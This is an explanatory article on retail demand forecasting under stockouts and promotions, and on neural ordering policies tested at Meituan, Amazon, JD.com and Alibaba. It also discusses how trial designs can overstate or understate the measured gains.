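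When a stockout cuts sales short, the sales record is right-censored, meaning that true demand lies above the recorded sales. When a promotion raises sales, a retailer that wants to know demand without the promotion knows only that it was below the recorded sales, so the record is left-censored. *A Deep Learning Framework for Quantile Demand Forecasting in E-commerce* (Ye, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied both kinds of censoring at the Chinese retail platform Meituan. On two of its grocery services, stockouts capped almost a fifth of the sales records, and promotions inflated another 4% to 6%.

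### The reweighted loss

Ye and colleagues keep the pinball loss for ordinary days and change it for censored ones. Take a day on which the shop sold out at R units, and let τ_R = F(R | x) be the probability that demand is at most R. If τ is at most τ_R, the quantile is no higher than R. Demand was then certainly above the quantile, so the ordinary loss, with R in place of the outcome, pushes the forecast in the right direction. If τ is larger, demand may have been on either side of the quantile, and the loss becomes

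w · ρ_τ(R, q̂) + (1 − w) · ρ_τ(z, q̂), with w = (τ − τ_R)/(1 − τ_R),

where z is a very large number. The weight w is the probability that demand was below the quantile, given that it was above R. In the steady shop 100 is the median, so τ_R = 0.5, and w = 0.8 for the 0.9 quantile. A sold-out day then counts 80% as a day below the forecast and 20% as a day above it. With these weights, the expected loss over the shop's records is smallest at 112.8, the right answer.

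For a promotion day with sales L, the loss mirrors this. When τ is below τ_L = F(L | x), the loss puts weight (τ_L − τ)/τ_L on L and the rest on a very large negative number. If a promotion lifts sales to 130, which ordinary demand almost never reaches, then at τ = 0.9 the loss counts about 90% of that day as demand below the forecast. The upward and downward pushes on the estimate nearly cancel, so the day has almost no effect on it.

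Ye and colleagues prove that no forecast has a smaller expected loss than the true quantile, provided that the weights are correct and that censoring is independent of demand given the features. Other forecasts can have the same expected loss, though. If the shop had stocked 100 units every day, the pushes would cancel at every forecast above 100, so 105 and 150 would have the same loss. The method therefore needs some days with ample stock for similar products and conditions.

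The weights depend on F, which the network is still learning. For each batch, the software estimates τ_R from the network's current quantiles, holds the weights fixed and takes one training step. This is a version of the expectation–maximisation algorithm, a standard method for missing data. Under mild conditions it converges to a point where the updates stop, but convergence does not guarantee that the weights at that point are correct.

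Independence is the more doubtful condition. It requires that, once the features are known, the stock level and the promotion carry no further information about demand. It fails if a manager orders extra for a festival that is missing from the records. It also fails if promotions begin because a product is selling badly, which is possible at Meituan, where promotions are reactive and unplanned. In that case, the days without promotions have higher demand than usual and the forecast is too high. Ye and colleagues argue that features such as price and promotions capture the main influences of this kind.

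### Results in simulation and at Meituan

In each simulation run, Ye and colleagues generated 300,000 cases from a known demand function with three features, censored some of the outcomes and scored the forecasts against the true demand. The reweighted loss scored 0.086 on a measure based on the pinball loss, where lower is better, compared with 0.092 for the best alternative and 0.093 for leaving out the censored cases. Its calibration error against true demand was 0.486, hardly better than the 0.492 from leaving them out.

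The gain looks much larger, 0.086 against 0.154, on a calibration measure that the researchers designed for censored data. This measure spreads each sold-out case over the higher quantile levels according to the model's own distribution, so these cases cannot test the model's predictions above the recorded sales. The measure is still useful for choosing between models, because its rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.74 with rankings by true calibration, compared with 0.49 for a measure that uses only uncensored cases.

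Meituan then ran a seven-day trial, randomly assigning products from several warehouses to the new model or its existing algorithm with equal probability. With the same share of products sold out, the new model reduced the overstock rate (excess stock relative to sales) by 8%. Ye and colleagues do not describe the existing algorithm, so it may also have used quantile forecasts. They do not report the number of products or a margin of error, and seven days include only one weekend.

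### Networks that output the order

When unsold stock is worthless by evening, the best order is exactly a single quantile of demand. But most goods keep, and deliveries take days or weeks, so each order affects the next. Several retailers have therefore trained networks that output the order directly. During training, the network places orders in a simulation that replays past demand, and the software adjusts its weights to improve the total result. This form of reinforcement learning extends training on decision cost to a whole sequence of decisions.

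*Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) reports a 26-week trial at Amazon that randomly divided 10,000 products between a neural network that orders without a quantile forecast and the existing newsvendor rule, which orders up to a quantile of total demand until delivery. Stock was 12% lower under the network, with a margin of 6 points, and revenue did not differ significantly. *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues, 2024) gives a reduction of 15.2% for the same trial, which is within that margin.

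The first network had trained on simulated deliveries that always arrived complete and in one shipment. Real suppliers often send only part of an order or spread it over several weeks, so Andaz and colleagues trained a new network on deliveries like these. They compared it with a rule that again ordered up to a target level, in two more randomised trials that each lasted several months and covered thousands of products. The new network raised sales revenue minus the cost of goods by 3.5% in one trial and 2.7% in the other. Stock rose by 11.1% and 3.3%, so these gains came from selling more, whereas the first network had reduced stock.

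JD.com, another large Chinese retailer, ran a non-randomised 30-day trial in September 2025. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ORPR*, first trained a network to imitate the decisions of an optimisation model and then improved it with reinforcement learning. JD.com's managers chose 331 snack products for the network, favouring those whose automatic orders staff rarely changed. The researchers matched these products with similar ones that stayed under the existing algorithm, which optimises orders against targets for availability and stock. The new network forecasts demand as a single number, not a quantile.

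The products under the new network held 5.27 fewer days of stock than the matched ones, and their in-stock rate was 2.29 points higher. But part of both differences already existed in September 2024, a year earlier, when both groups used the old algorithm. After subtracting the earlier differences, Zhao and colleagues found a reduction of 4.07 days of stock and a gain of only 0.47 points in the in-stock rate. About four fifths of the apparent gain in availability therefore reflected which products the managers had chosen. This method, difference-in-differences, removes stable differences between the groups, but not the effect of a change during the year that affected only one of them.

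*DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that has completely replaced Alibaba's earlier ordering rules, which were either learned policies or calculations based on an estimated demand model. The network chooses the weights in a weighted sum of past and forecast demand, which gives a target stock level. The system then orders enough to bring stock, including goods in transit, up to that target.

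In a July 2024 pilot, Alibaba applied the network to 10% of its imported products, picking ones with stock problems. Compared with the other 90%, their turnover time (the average time a unit stays in stock) fell by 9.5 days and their stockout rate by 0.83 percentage points. Products picked for having problems tend to improve anyway, so these figures probably overstate the effect.

In April 2025 Alibaba extended the network to all imported and 87% of domestic products, leaving too few others for a comparison group. Xie and colleagues therefore simulated what the old rules would have done that month. Compared with the simulation, turnover time under the network was one day shorter for imported products and two days shorter for domestic ones, with no distinguishable change in stockouts. An error in the simulation could look like an effect of the network. Alibaba estimates that the lower stock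 saves about 13.3 million yuan a year in capital costs. By October 2025 the network managed more than a million combinations of product and warehouse.

| Trial | Length | Comparison | Quantile in the old rule | Quantile in the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meituan | 7 days | random split of products | not stated | yes |
| Amazon, first trial | 26 weeks | random split of products | yes, as the target level | no |
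| Amazon, two later trials | several months each | random split of products | probably, as the target level | no |
| JD.com | 30 days | matched products | not stated | no |
| Alibaba, pilot | July 2024 | the other imported products | not stated | none described |
| Alibaba, main rollout | April 2025 | simulation of the old rules | not stated | none described |

### Learned policies against quantile rules, offline

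None of these trials compared a learned policy with a well-tuned quantile network, but several offline studies come closer. Madeka and colleagues replayed 19 weeks of demand and expressed each rule's profit as a share of what perfect knowledge of the future would have earned. Starting from the stock that the newsvendor rule had left, the learned policy earned 79.3%, the newsvendor rule 65.5%, and a simpler rule built on quantile forecasts 56.5%. Scaling the newsvendor target by the expected delivery time raised its result to 74.3%, closing almost two thirds of the gap to the learned policy. The standard rule assumes that customers wait for sold-out goods and so use up part of the next delivery. Most of them buy elsewhere instead, so the rule orders too much.

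In JD.com's offline test on 5,319 snack products, the choice of quantile level had a large effect on cost. Ordering the predicted 0.5 quantile for every product cost 104% more than the learned policy, and ordering the 0.85 quantile cost 60% more. A rule that set the level from shortage and holding costs, and assumed a gamma distribution for demand, cost only 3% more than the learned policy and 7% less than JD.com's existing algorithm. A learned policy's win over an existing algorithm in a field trial is therefore weak evidence that the policy would beat a well-chosen quantile.

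Alvo, Russo and Kanoria (2023), in *Neural Inventory Control in Networks via Hindsight Differentiable Policy Optimization*, made the comparison more favorable to the quantile rules. They trained a network on sales data from Corporación Favorita, a large grocery chain in Ecuador, to forecast the distribution of demand until delivery, then tuned several ways of ordering from its quantiles to keep costs low. The learned policy still did consistently better when unmet demand was lost. The supermarket study by Han, Hu and Shen, who trained a quantile network on stocking cost, is also offline evidence. If the records in such a study contain sales instead of demand, past stock levels limit the demand on which all the rules are judged.

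Offline gains can also shrink in the field. In simulation, the second Amazon network earned 18% more than a newsvendor rule. In the trials, it earned 3.5% and 2.7% more than the existing rule. The two comparison rules may have differed, but the network also had the advantage of being evaluated in the simulator it was trained in.

### What a trial does not measure

The trials measure stock and stockouts, not forecast coverage. If a shop restocks daily and discards leftovers, the share of days without a stockout is the coverage of its stock level, so stockouts are closely linked to forecast coverage. But when goods keep and deliveries take weeks, today's stock reflects several past orders, and either a late delivery or a low forecast can empty a shelf. An average over thousands of products would also hide a problem like the one at the chain's volatile shop.

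A trial also cannot measure the newsvendor cost directly, because nobody counts the customers who find a product sold out. Xie and colleagues give this as a reason why Alibaba judges its policies by stockout rate and turnover time. Shops with the same stockout rate can lose very different numbers of sales. At their optimal stock levels, the steady and volatile shops both sell out on 10% of days, but the average shortage on those days is 4.7 units in the steady shop and 14.2 in the volatile one. Madeka and colleagues estimate lost demand by multiplying a sold-out product's page views by the usual rate at which views become sales. This assumes that people who view a sold-out product would have bought it as often as other visitors.

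A trial that runs both rules side by side can also overstate the saving from switching every product to the new rule, because products share warehouse space. Suppose two products, each with the steady shop's demand, share a space for 210 units. Without that limit, the retailer would stock 100 units of each under the old rule and 112.8 under the new one. If the new rule is used for both, each gets 105 units, which saves 15.1 a day per product compared with the old rule. If each rule is used for one product, and both are cut by the same amount to fit the space, the product under the new rule gets 111.4 units and the other gets 98.6. The difference in their daily costs is then about 28, almost twice the true saving.

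Chen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Designs for Multi-Item Multi-Period Inventory Control*, work out the direction of such errors for profit. They assume uniformly distributed demand, immediate delivery, and limits on how scarce space is and how fast demand changes. They study splitting by product, switchback trials, in which all products alternate between the rules from one period to the next, and a design that draws a rule at random for every product in every period.

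| What the new forecast improves | Split by product | Switchback | Random for each product and period |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is less often too low on average | too high or correct | too low or correct | no higher than the split by product |
| It has less random error, with many products | nearly correct | too high or correct | same as switchback |

The error in a switchback trial comes from stock left over when the trial switches between rules. A new rule that raises stock levels leaves more goods behind, and some of them are then sold during the old rule's periods, which get the revenue without the purchase cost. A new rule that reduces random error leaves fewer goods behind and benefits from the old rule's leftovers. In the first case, the switchback result also depends on the new rule increasing leftovers overall, which may not happen when space is very tight.

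Chen and colleagues then replayed real sales from 898 shops in 18 cities, adding estimates of the demand hidden by stockouts and letting some customers switch to similar products. For the first case, they compared a forecast trained on raw sales, which was 16% too low overall, with one trained on the estimated demand, which was 2% too high. Splitting by product overstated the gain when space was tight or moderate. The switchback design tended to understate the gain, and its results were much noisier because the simulated trial lasted only seven days.

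Meituan's trial resembles this case, because it split by product and the new model corrects forecasts that stockouts had made too low. Its 8% improvement may therefore be too high if warehouse space was short, although the theorem concerns profit and Meituan measured excess stock at a fixed stockout rate. The same applies to Amazon's second trial, where the new network held 11% more stock, possibly at the expense of products under the old rule. Chen and colleagues recommend randomising each product in each period when space is tight and the new forecast mainly corrects a bias, and splitting by product when space is plentiful or the new forecast mainly reduces random error.
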